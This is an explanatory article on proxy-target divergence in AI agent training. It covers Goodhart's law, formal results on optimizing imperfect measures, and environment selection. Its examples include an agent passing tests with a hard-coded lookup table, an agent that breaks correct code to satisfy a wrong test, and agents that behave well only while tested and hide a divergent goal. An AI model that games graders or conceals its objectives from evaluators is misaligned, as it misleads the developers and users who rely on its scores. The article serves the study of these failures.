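# Proxy-target divergence in training and evaluation environments for AI agents

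## Environments, scores and the goals they stand for

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a result over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers train and test agents in environments, each consisting of a set of tasks, a setting in which the agent can act, and a grader that scores each attempt. They usually choose environments using numbers too, such as how often the agent succeeds, how much it still seems to have left to learn, and how well it does on a benchmark afterwards. Proxy-target divergence occurs when such a number (the proxy) rises while the thing it stands for (the target) stays the same or gets worse.

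Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They cite a September 2025 press report that the AI developer Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in the following year. Their respondents cared most that a high score should mean the agent had really done the task.

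### A coding task

As Barber and Denain describe it, a typical coding environment starts from a repository (a project's code and its change history) at a commit, or saved state, where some of the project's tests fail. The setting supplies an operating system and tools, and the grader runs the tests.

In a hypothetical environment, the repository holds a small library for handling dates. The agent's instruction is to fix the function that counts the days between two dates, which goes wrong when the interval contains 29 February. The grader runs three tests that fail now and should pass after a correct repair, plus forty that pass now and should still pass afterward. The reward is 1 if all 43 pass and 0 otherwise.

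Whoever wrote that instruction wants a function that is right for every pair of dates. The three new tests cover three pairs.

### The inner loop: training the agent

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formalism. The agent has a policy, $\pi$, which maps everything it has seen so far to a probability for each possible next action. In a language-model agent, the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) determine the policy. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected return $J(\pi)$, the average total reward under the policy, with later rewards discounted. The date task gives a single reward at the end, so without discounting $J(\pi)$ is the solve rate, the share of attempts in which all 43 tests pass.

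In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, the agent gets little information from the grader. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method weights each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If passing earns 1, failing earns 0 and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. Apart from a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, the calculation uses nothing else about the attempts, so it doesn't distinguish between different ways of passing.

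If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

### The outer loop: choosing the environment

Developers have to choose how hard to make tasks, since a task that is too easy or too hard wastes computing time. Several of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a solve rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with solve rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, expecting the 0% tasks to become learnable later. According to the same account, developers drop a task once the agent solves it about 70% of the time. Li and colleagues use the term "difficulty-driven evolution" for the general practice of changing the environment to keep pace with the agent. The resulting sequence of tasks is called a curriculum, and the process that picks or edits the environments is called the outer loop. The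 outer loop may be an engineer with a spreadsheet, a fixed rule, or another language model that writes new tasks.

The two loops fit on two lines:

$$\text{inner loop:}\quad \pi_e \approx \arg\max_{\pi} J_e(\pi)$$

$$\text{outer loop:}\quad e^{*} \in \arg\max_{e \in E} S(\pi_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of available environments and $e$ is one of them. $J_e(\pi)$ is the expected reward that the grader in $e$ gives to policy $\pi$, and "arg max" means the choice that maximizes the quantity after it. $\pi_e$ is the policy that training on $e$ produces. The equality is approximate because real training stops early, starts from particular weights and involves chance. $S$ is the score used to compare environments, and $e^{*}$ is the environment with the best score. This is a bi-level optimization because the outer choice of environment depends on the result of an inner optimization over policies.

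The developer wants a high value of $T(\pi_e)$, where the target $T$ is a capability (something the agent is able to do) or a disposition (how it tends to act across situations, including untested ones). $T$ appears in neither line. If it were easy to compute, developers would use it in place of $S$. The outer loop therefore guarantees, at best, that no other environment in $E$ yields a higher $S$, and a rejected environment might well have yielded a higher $T$.

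Training to completion on every candidate costs too much in practice. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of roughly 2,400 dollars of computing per task. The outer loop therefore often scores the current agent and uses the result to predict what training on $e$ would do. A solve rate between 3% and 70% is one such predictor. Researchers have also proposed finer predictors, such as regret and learnability, which have their own theory.

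### Where proxy and target can part

The date task can go wrong in the grading, in the selection of tasks, and in the final test.

An agent can pass all 43 tests without fixing the function by adding a small table with the right answers for the three tested pairs of dates. The function is then still wrong for nearly every interval with a leap day in it. The real project fixed this bug years ago, so if the people who built the environment left the later commits in the repository, the agent can also copy the fix from them. Barber and Denain report this worry from an interviewee, along with agents that search for a published solution. A milder problem is a repair that is genuine but clumsy. Another interviewee remarked that many programs pass the same tests, and some of them are much better engineered than others. Environment builders reduce these problems through repeated rounds of attack and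 patching, and models have become less prone to such tricks over the past year, but the people interviewed still consider the problem their top concern.

Even with a perfect grader, a task's solve rate doesn't show why the agent fails. Suppose the agent solves the date task 30% of the time, so the outer loop keeps the task. The agent may be unreliable on the rule for century years (2000 was a leap year, 1900 was not), in which case practice will teach it the rule. Or the instruction may not say whether to count both end days, and the agent guesses the convention correctly in three attempts out of ten. Practice will then teach it one project's convention. Similarly, a 0% solve rate can mean that a task is hard or that it is impossible, which is why one founder of an environment company wanted a second person to solve such tasks blind before anyone relied on them.

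A weak grader and a careless selection rule also make each other worse. Suppose the outer loop chooses between two versions of the date task by how much the solve rate rises during training. One version always tests the same three pairs of dates, and the other draws new pairs each time. On the fixed version, the agent starts using the lookup table and its solve rate rises from 5% to 60%. On the other, it has to learn the calendar and its solve rate rises from 5% to 30%. The rule therefore picks the fixed version, favoring the worse test even though nobody intended it to.

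Even sound tasks with sound graders may teach little of what the developer wants. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, but one founder told Barber and Denain that skill gained on them transfers less well to other work. This is a single remark with no measurement to support it, so it only illustrates the possibility.

Finally, the developer tests the trained agent on repositories not used in training or selection (a held-out test), and it fixes 80% of the bugs. If the target is a capability, such as being useful to working programmers, the 80% score is relevant but incomplete. Working programmers give vague instructions, change their minds halfway and seldom have a failing test ready, whereas developers typically build benchmarks around a single instruction and a single answer. If the target is a disposition, such as admitting when it can't find the bug instead of forcing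 the tests to pass some other way, the score is close to irrelevant. To measure that disposition, the test would have to include opportunities to cheat and a grader that could detect when the agent took them.

Fixing one of these mismatches doesn't fix the others. Better tests for the date library won't make 30% a better predictor of learning, and a careful curriculum won't make the final benchmark more like real work.

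### Reward hacking, overfitting and goal misgeneralization

People often confuse three failures that need different remedies. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. The lookup table is an example. The agent doesn't do the task even in training, so anyone who reads its code carefully can catch the problem there.

In ordinary overfitting, the agent does complete the training tasks, but what it has learned doesn't carry over to new ones. For example, an agent trained for too long on the same two hundred repositories may memorize the repair for each without ever learning to find bugs in general. It then can't find the bug in a new repository, so a held-out test exposes the weakness immediately.

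Goal misgeneralization is less visible. The agent learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. If the failing tests are correct in every training task, "make the tests pass" and "make the program do what the user needs" lead to the same edits, so agents pursuing either goal earn the same reward. Suppose an agent that learned the first goal is then given a user's project in which one test is mistaken. It skillfully breaks a correct function to make that test pass, because it has kept its coding ability but its goal no longer matches the intended one. This agent would still get full marks on held-out tasks from the same source as the training tasks, because the tests in those repositories are also correct.

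The line between reward hacking and overfitting is not always sharp. An agent that uses a lookup table fails on new dates, much as an overfitted agent does. The lookup table is a reward hack because the agent received reward without ever doing the task.

### Why a disposition is harder to measure than a capability

If an agent fixes the leap-year bug once by legitimate means, it is able to fix it. One failure doesn't prove that the agent lacks the ability, since a clearer instruction might have drawn out the right answer. A single instance of good behaviour can't establish a disposition, because a disposition covers a range of situations and an agent that behaves well in one may behave badly in another.

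Repeating a test gives stronger evidence that an agent won't cheat, but the evidence builds slowly. Suppose an agent has 300 chances to cheat and takes none. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a cheating rate of about 1 in 100, which would mean a thousand cases over a hundred thousand jobs. Even this conclusion assumes that the 300 tests resemble the later jobs. Often they can't, because testers are least willing to stage the situations that matter most, where real money or real access is at stake.

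Testing can also change the behaviour being tested. An agent can't fake the ability to count leap days if the grader is sound, but it can fake good behaviour for as long as a test lasts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A search over a space rich enough to contain agents may find one whose objective differs from the objective behind the search, and that agent would have an incentive to hide the difference. The paper is an informal survey of open problems and reports no experiment, so it supports the possibility but doesn't show how often it occurs. The concern grows as models get better at telling when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

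### From monetary policy to machine learning

The general idea is older and comes from economics and social science. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable relation between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for giving up direct limits on lending and steering by interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the new policy, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits in new ways. In 1975 he summed up the lesson in a half-joking remark for a conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which says that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed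 upon it" for purposes of control.

The psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with something closer to cheating. He held that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, which closely resembles the date task, schools in Texarkana, USA, paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the test. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the two men with independent discoveries and puts Campbell first.

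The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law is neither man's. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities that draws on earlier work by Keith Hoskin: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry, gives the page.)

Proxies are seldom avoidable. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) argues that when a society uses competition to promote an abstract goal, it has to rank the competitors by something measurable. Training an agent has the same requirement, because the inner loop can only increase a numerical score. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) illustrates "proxy gaming" in both settings, with a boat-racing reward that left boats on fire and the story of colonial Hanoi, where residents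 who were paid per rat tail cut off the tails and let the rats go.

How far the law holds is a matter of dispute. A research team interviewed by the University of Bonn (2023) sees a single principle at work in all such cases, a pressure that pushes the measure away from its goal. Strathern's sentence, read literally, is stronger still, and it is too strong. Campbell himself thought that the American census and the cost-of-living index had held up fairly well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a more careful line: not every proxy turns harmful, and more optimization does not always mean a worse result, but a correlation between proxy and target is no assurance either. In the notation above, $S$ and $T$ may rise and fall together across all the policies anyone has observed, and still

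$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi} S(\pi) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi} T(\pi).$$

The date library example shows why. If fifty competent programmers each wrote a repair, nearly all the repairs that passed the three tests would be correct, because none of the programmers would be trying only to pass those tests. But correct programs are a small minority of all the programs that pass, which include lookup tables. A search guided only by the tests draws from this larger set. How badly it does depends on the measure and on how strongly the search optimizes it, and the formal results on imperfect measures address this dependence.

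## What the mathematics says about optimizing an imperfect measure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a measure can fail under optimization pressure. Their goal $G$ and measure $M$ correspond to the target $T$ and score $S$ of the two loops. In their basic model, a regulator (here, the developer) keeps only the candidates whose $M$ is above a threshold. The mechanisms differ in what happens to $G$ as the threshold rises, and why.

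### Four mechanisms

Because an inexact measure contains error, the candidates with the highest $M$ tend to be those whose errors raised their scores the most. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. A developer who tries thirty versions of an environment and keeps the one whose agent did best on a benchmark will usually see that agent score lower on a second, similar benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that people can reduce this effect but not avoid it.

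In extremal Goodhart, the relation between $M$ and $G$ holds over the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. Suppose that in real repositories, repairs that change more lines are harder for agents. An outer loop that selects hard tasks by counting changed lines will end up with repairs of five thousand lines, most of which are mechanical renamings, because a different process produces the changes beyond a certain length. The same failure can occur even when the process stays the same, if someone fits too simple a formula to a narrow range of data and relies on it outside that range.

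Causal Goodhart requires an intervention on the measure. Carefulness may lead agents both to write extra tests and to fix more bugs, so a developer who selects agents that already write many tests will get careful agents. But if the developer starts rewarding extra tests, agents will write more of them without becoming more careful. The crudest intervention is to set the measure directly, such as by deleting the hardest test to raise the solve rate.

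In adversarial Goodhart, a measure stops working because another party, with goals of its own, has a reason to game it. For example, a start-up that gets paid for every task with a solve rate between 3% and 70% can make an easy task qualify by adding a test that fails at random.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, since the Bank of England's problem was not measurement noise. But noise alone can make results fall well short of expectations, and its effect is the easiest to calculate.

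### Normal errors, and the best of a hundred

Write the measure as the goal plus an error:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Let $G$ and $\xi$ be independent, each following the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a candidate has $M = m$, then $G$ and $\xi$ add up to $m$, and since nothing distinguishes them statistically, each accounts for half of it on average. In general, for normal variables with mean 0,

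$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m .$$

The top 10% of candidates by $M$ average about 2.5 on the measure and 1.2 on the goal. The top 1% average about 3.8 and 1.9, and the top 0.1% about 4.8 and 2.4. The average goal value is always half the average measure, but stricter selection still yields better candidates on average, so a measure's imperfection is not in itself a reason to stop optimizing.

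Picking the highest-scoring candidate works less well when the candidates hardly differ. Suppose a team builds 100 equally good versions of an environment, trains an agent on each, and tests each agent on 625 tasks. If an agent solves about half the tasks, its score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, since $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/625} = 0.02$. The largest of 100 independent standard normal draws is about 2.5 on average, so the top version will score about 5 points above average even though it is no better than the rest. This lead would be about 3 points with 10 versions and about 6.5 with 1,000, so testing more versions raises the winning score without improving the environment.

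If the versions do differ, say with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner appears about 5.6 points ahead. By the formula above, a fifth of that reflects real quality, so the true lead is about 1.1 points. That lead is worth having, but a team that reports 5.6 overstates it about fivefold. Retesting the winner on held-out tasks corrects this, because the errors on the new tasks did not affect the selection. These figures assume that the errors of different versions are independent. If all the versions take the same 625 tasks, they share some of their errors, and the apparent lead shrinks.

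### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring half-and-half result depends on the shape of the error's distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) keeps $G$ and $\xi$ independent and varies the tail of the error, which is how fast the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. A normal tail shrinks the fastest of the three kinds considered here. An exponential tail shrinks by a constant factor with every added unit of error. A power-law tail shrinks by a constant factor only with every doubling of the error, which leaves a real chance of enormous errors.

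The table shows this effect for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each entry is the expected goal among candidates whose measure is at least $m$. A candidate picked at random has an expected goal of 0.5.

| Error | $m=2$ | $m=5$ | $m=10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Power law, density proportional to $x^{-4}$ from 1 upwards | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

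If the error is normally distributed, harder selection keeps raising the expected goal value. If the error is exponential, harder selection stops helping. If it follows a power law, the expected goal value first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, its value without selection.

To reach a measure of 10, the best possible candidate, with $G=1$, needs an error of at least 9, and the worst, with $G=0$, needs an error of at least 10. Under the normal error, the best candidate is about 15,000 times as likely as the worst to reach 10. Under the exponential it is 2.7 times as likely, and under the power law only 1.4 times. At high thresholds, nearly every candidate that passes under the power law does so because of an unusually large error, and errors that large occur at nearly the same rate for good and bad candidates.

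El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the exponential case weak Goodhart and the power-law case strong Goodhart, because in the latter $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top candidates. If the density of the error falls off as $x^{-\beta}$, errors above a large $x$ exceed it by an average of $x/(\beta-2)$, which grows with $x$. Candidates with a low $G$ needed a larger error to pass the threshold, so they overshoot it by more on average, and the highest scores tend to go to worse candidates.

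"Harm" here means losing the gains of moderate selection. If the error is independent of $G$, a higher $G$ never reduces a candidate's chance of passing the threshold, so the expected $G$ of those who pass can't fall below the average for the whole pool.

The result also requires the exponent $\beta$ to be above 3, because otherwise the variance is infinite and the correlation is undefined. The plateau and the collapse above both assume a bounded goal. If the goal has a power-law tail as well, the heavier tail dominates at the top, so the measure becomes almost perfect there when the goal's tail is heavier. For a bounded goal with power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb: if $M$ and $G$ have correlation $\rho$ in the whole pool, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$. That fraction is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9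 and the top 14% at 0.99, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds don't carry over to other settings. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own example with power laws for both goal and error, the problem began only at around one candidate in four million.

### Errors that depend on the goal

The most doubtful assumption is that the error is independent of the goal value. An agent that writes a lookup table instead of doing the task raises its score, and its error is large because its goal value is low.

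El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal value falls without limit as selection tightens. This happens because the error's tail gets heavier as the goal value gets worse, so the highest scores come from the worst candidates. They also simulate a recommender system whose user drifts towards whatever the system has shown before, with a measure that underestimates this drift. Over 100,000 random settings of the system, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, which most people would call good. The setting that is best by the measure scores 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, although a goal value of 56,539 was achievable. They present the simulation only as an illustration.

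Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped independence in two cases. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For a high threshold $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m .$$

If the goal varies more than the error ($a>b$), then $a+c$ is positive whatever the covariance, and the goal keeps rising with the threshold. The correlation between $M$ and $G$ among cases above the threshold still fades to zero, but they call this case benign. The goal can fall only if $a+c$ is negative, meaning $M$ and $G$ were already negatively correlated before any optimization. Ordinary data could have revealed that correlation.

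In their other case, there is no such warning. The goal follows an exponential distribution, the error has a power-law tail, and the two are dependent, so that large errors occur with small goal values. Harder selection then drives the expected goal to zero, the lowest value it can take. A lighter tail makes it fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. This is one constructed example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open what happens when goal and error are dependent and both have heavy tails. They also use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, so the power-law row of the table, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang count as strong, is weak under the newer definition.

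### Proxies that nobody can hack

Selection from a fixed pool is a fair model of an outer loop with a hundred finished agents to choose from. The inner loop is different, because it moves through a vast space of possible policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe in such a space, whatever path the training takes. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

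$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, a gain on the proxy can never be a loss on the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. This proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, at 1 each, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the one room it omits is never worth more than a room it counts.

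The safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, only because the robot then has more policies to choose from. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half, and does nothing else, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The worse robot therefore scores higher on the proxy.

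Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general situation in environments with finitely many states and actions. In these environments, the expected return is a weighted sum of a policy's visit counts, which are how often it takes each action in each state. Two such sums either rank all policies the same way, or some change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. If the set of policies has any volume, some policy in it can be changed slightly in that direction without leaving the set. Over any such set, an unhackable proxy must therefore either be constant, which makes it useless, or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. This remains true if the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still have volume.

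For a finite set of policies, by contrast, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts. The proof gradually changes the true reward until it ranks two policies as equal, just before their order would reverse. An outer loop that compares a hundred trained agents is choosing from a finite set, so it falls under this result. But the theorem only guarantees that such a proxy exists, and finding it requires knowledge of the true reward.

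The impossibility result rests on a definition that counts any disagreement between proxy and target, even about policies that training would never reach. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but Skalse and colleagues point out that no one expects a robot to stumble on that policy. They say that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and suggest that later definitions should weigh disagreements by size or by how likely training is to meet them. The theorem does rule out a safety argument based on the proxy alone, with no reference to how much training optimizes it or which policies training reaches.

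### Why the true reward rises first and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in the same space. Training on the proxy means moving the policy's point as far as possible in the proxy's direction within the solid.

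A two-dimensional example shows how optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Let the true reward of a point $(x,y)$ be $y$ and the proxy be $x+y$, so the directions that increase them fastest are 45° apart. Training starts at $(0,0)$ and can't cross the line $x+2y=3$ or go below $y=0$. It moves diagonally, raising both rewards, until it reaches the line at $(1,1)$, where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 1. The proxy is still the same function there, but the boundary leaves no way to increase it without lowering the true reward. Training then slides along the line to $(3,0)$, where the proxy is 3 and the true reward is 0 again.

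If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90° and optimization starts in the interior, the true reward is guaranteed to rise at first. Each wall after that bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so more optimization brings more risk. To measure how often the true reward rises and then drops, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random worlds of up to 512 states. Their proxies blended the true reward with a second random reward. The drop occurred in 19.3% of their experiments. Because the rewards were random and the worlds small, this figure doesn't estimate the failure rate of proxies that people design, but it shows that the drop is neither universal nor rare.

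They derive a stopping rule from the same picture. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. At each step, divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance moved in visit counts, and stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert ,$$

where $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector, leaving out any part of it that makes no difference between policies. A slow gain means that the path has turned far from the proxy's direction, far enough that some reward within the angle $\theta$ would now be falling. In the flat example the right-hand side is 1. The diagonal stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the slide along the line only 0.45, so the rule stops training exactly at the corner.

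In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop. But it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any permitted reward would fall, and that reward is usually not the true one. If the real angle is larger than the developer believed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result may be as bad as training without the rule.

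### Reward models, 2022 and after

Researchers had seen the same rise and fall in language models before that explanation appeared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer and then used as graders. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimized GPT-3 language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

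They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, and RL is reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000, so it correctly predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

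In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, larger proxy models and more training data reduced the drop in gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization but didn't overoptimize more, though the experiments covered only two sizes. The paper also calculates, under simplifying assumptions, that training a fresh proxy on new data $k$ times during reinforcement learning would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. This would reduce only the part of the loss that $\beta$ describes.

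Gao and colleagues used the normal model to interpret the curves. The gold score fell as the proxy score rose, which regressional error alone can't explain, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, meaning that the proxy was scoring answers unlike any in its training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better from data in which no answer is absurdly long. They expected no adversarial effects, because they thought the models were too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. That caveat matters more now that models are stronger than GPT-3. The gold model was also only a stand-in for people, so the curves don't measure any gap between labels and what people really want.

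A common safeguard is to subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary of a 2024 theoretical result, when rewards are heavy-tailed there is always a policy with arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and low true reward. A model can move a tiny amount of probability onto an answer whose reward the proxy vastly overestimates, which adds little KL divergence but greatly raises the average proxy reward.

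### Paying for a means as if it were an end

The errors so far have been noise or blind spots. People also make the more systematic mistake of rewarding useful steps along with results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which doing this even slightly leads to the worst possible outcome.

The agent starts in a common state, which gives a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. It then reaches an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and leaving the common state takes 1,000 steps on average. An agent that always moves straight on to the goal earns 99 per round, and a round averages 1,002 steps, so it earns about 0.1 per step.

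Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 5 in the instrumental state, a twentieth of the real prize, because being there is a sign of progress. Under this proxy, the agent gets 5 per step by sitting still in that state, compared with about 0.1 per step by going round. It therefore sits still forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make this possible: the agent can't visit the highly rewarded state often, and it can stay in or return at will to a state that is valuable only because of the states it leads to. In the geometric picture, the reachable points form a nearly flat triangle, so a small change in the reward's direction moves the best point from one corner to another. A small angle between the proxy and true rewards therefore doesn't by itself ensure that optimizing the proxy will do well on the true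 reward.

A coding environment could acquire both properties if its builder added a bonus every time the agent reproduced the bug. Reproducing a bug is a sensible step towards fixing it, but an agent that can collect the bonus repeatedly has little reason to finish. Giving the bonus at most once per task would remove the problem here. The problem is harder to remove when the reward comes from human choices. People prefer a course of action partly for where it leads, and the standard method of learning rewards treats that preference as immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method recovers the long-run value of each state instead of its reward. They prove the severe outcome only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to later work.

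### Limiting the optimization

Optimizing a proxy can still work. Skalse and colleagues conclude that one has to limit the set of policies, limit the optimization, or use a method other than maximizing a reward. The stopping rule limits the optimization. Another approach keeps the trained policy near a reference policy whose behaviour people know and accept.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a 2025 framework that assumes the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ over the situations the reference policy visits. The framework counts a result as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's. The 2025 method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for visiting situations in different proportions from the reference policy.

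Liu and colleagues consider every true reward that is consistent with the correlation $r$, and choose the policy whose worst case among them is best. They show that if the true reward is in that set, its improvement over the reference policy is at least

$$r\,P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2},$$

in units of the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Here $P$ is the gain in proxy reward in its own standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. Take $r=0.9$ and a gain of $P=1$. With a modest departure of $\chi^2=2$, the true reward improves by at least 0.46. With $\chi^2=10$ the bound is −0.41, and the method can no longer promise that the agent got better. In their experiments, in five environments modelled on real problems, the method beat ORPO on worst-case reward.

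The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes visits. Elsewhere, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward, which can be arbitrarily bad. A language model gives nearly every action some small probability, so it may formally satisfy the condition, but the guarantee can become very weak. Suppose the reference agent solves a task 5% of the time, so that passing every time is a gain of about 4.4 standard deviations, and uses some trick once in a million attempts. An agent that always uses the trick has a $\chi^2$ of about a million, and at $r=0.9$ the bound is around −430. The method would rightly steer the agent away from the trick, but it would steer it just as strongly away from an equally rare, brilliant new way of debugging, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

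### Assumptions that real environments break

Both methods with guarantees need a number that describes the true reward, either the angle $\theta$ or the correlation $r$. Developers can estimate it by having experts review a sample of the agent's work. But the sample comes from existing agents, so developers learn little from it about behaviour that further training will produce. Karwowski et al. and Skalse et al. also assume a finite list of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. But an agent that works on a repository for hours acts on a long history, and its grader usually checks only the end result.

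The tail results also fit a typical coding environment poorly, because a grader that returns 0 or 1 can't produce an enormous error and no threshold can rise above a solve rate of 100%. Repeated selection can still do damage without a heavy tail. Suppose an agent tries an honest repair a hundred times as often as a lookup table, and that honest repairs pass half the time while lookup tables always pass. At first, 98% of passing attempts are honest. But if each round of training makes the agent imitate its passing attempts in the proportions in which they occurred, the odds in favour of the lookup table double every round, and after seven rounds it is the more common choice. How often real graders accept such solutions is an empirical question.

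All of these results also assume that the pool of candidates, the walls of the solid and the distribution of the error stay fixed during optimization. An outer loop changes the tasks in response to the agent, so the error that matters later may be on tasks that nobody has written yet.

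## The theory of choosing environments for a learning agent

A program can generate coding tasks by deleting random lines from working repositories, but most of the tasks will be useless, because many of the projects will no longer run and many of the deletions will be in code that no test covers. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with mazes. An agent had to find a goal on a grid of 169 squares, where a program could place up to 50 blocks of wall. Random blocks seldom form corridors, and agents trained on random grids never solved the two hardest test mazes.

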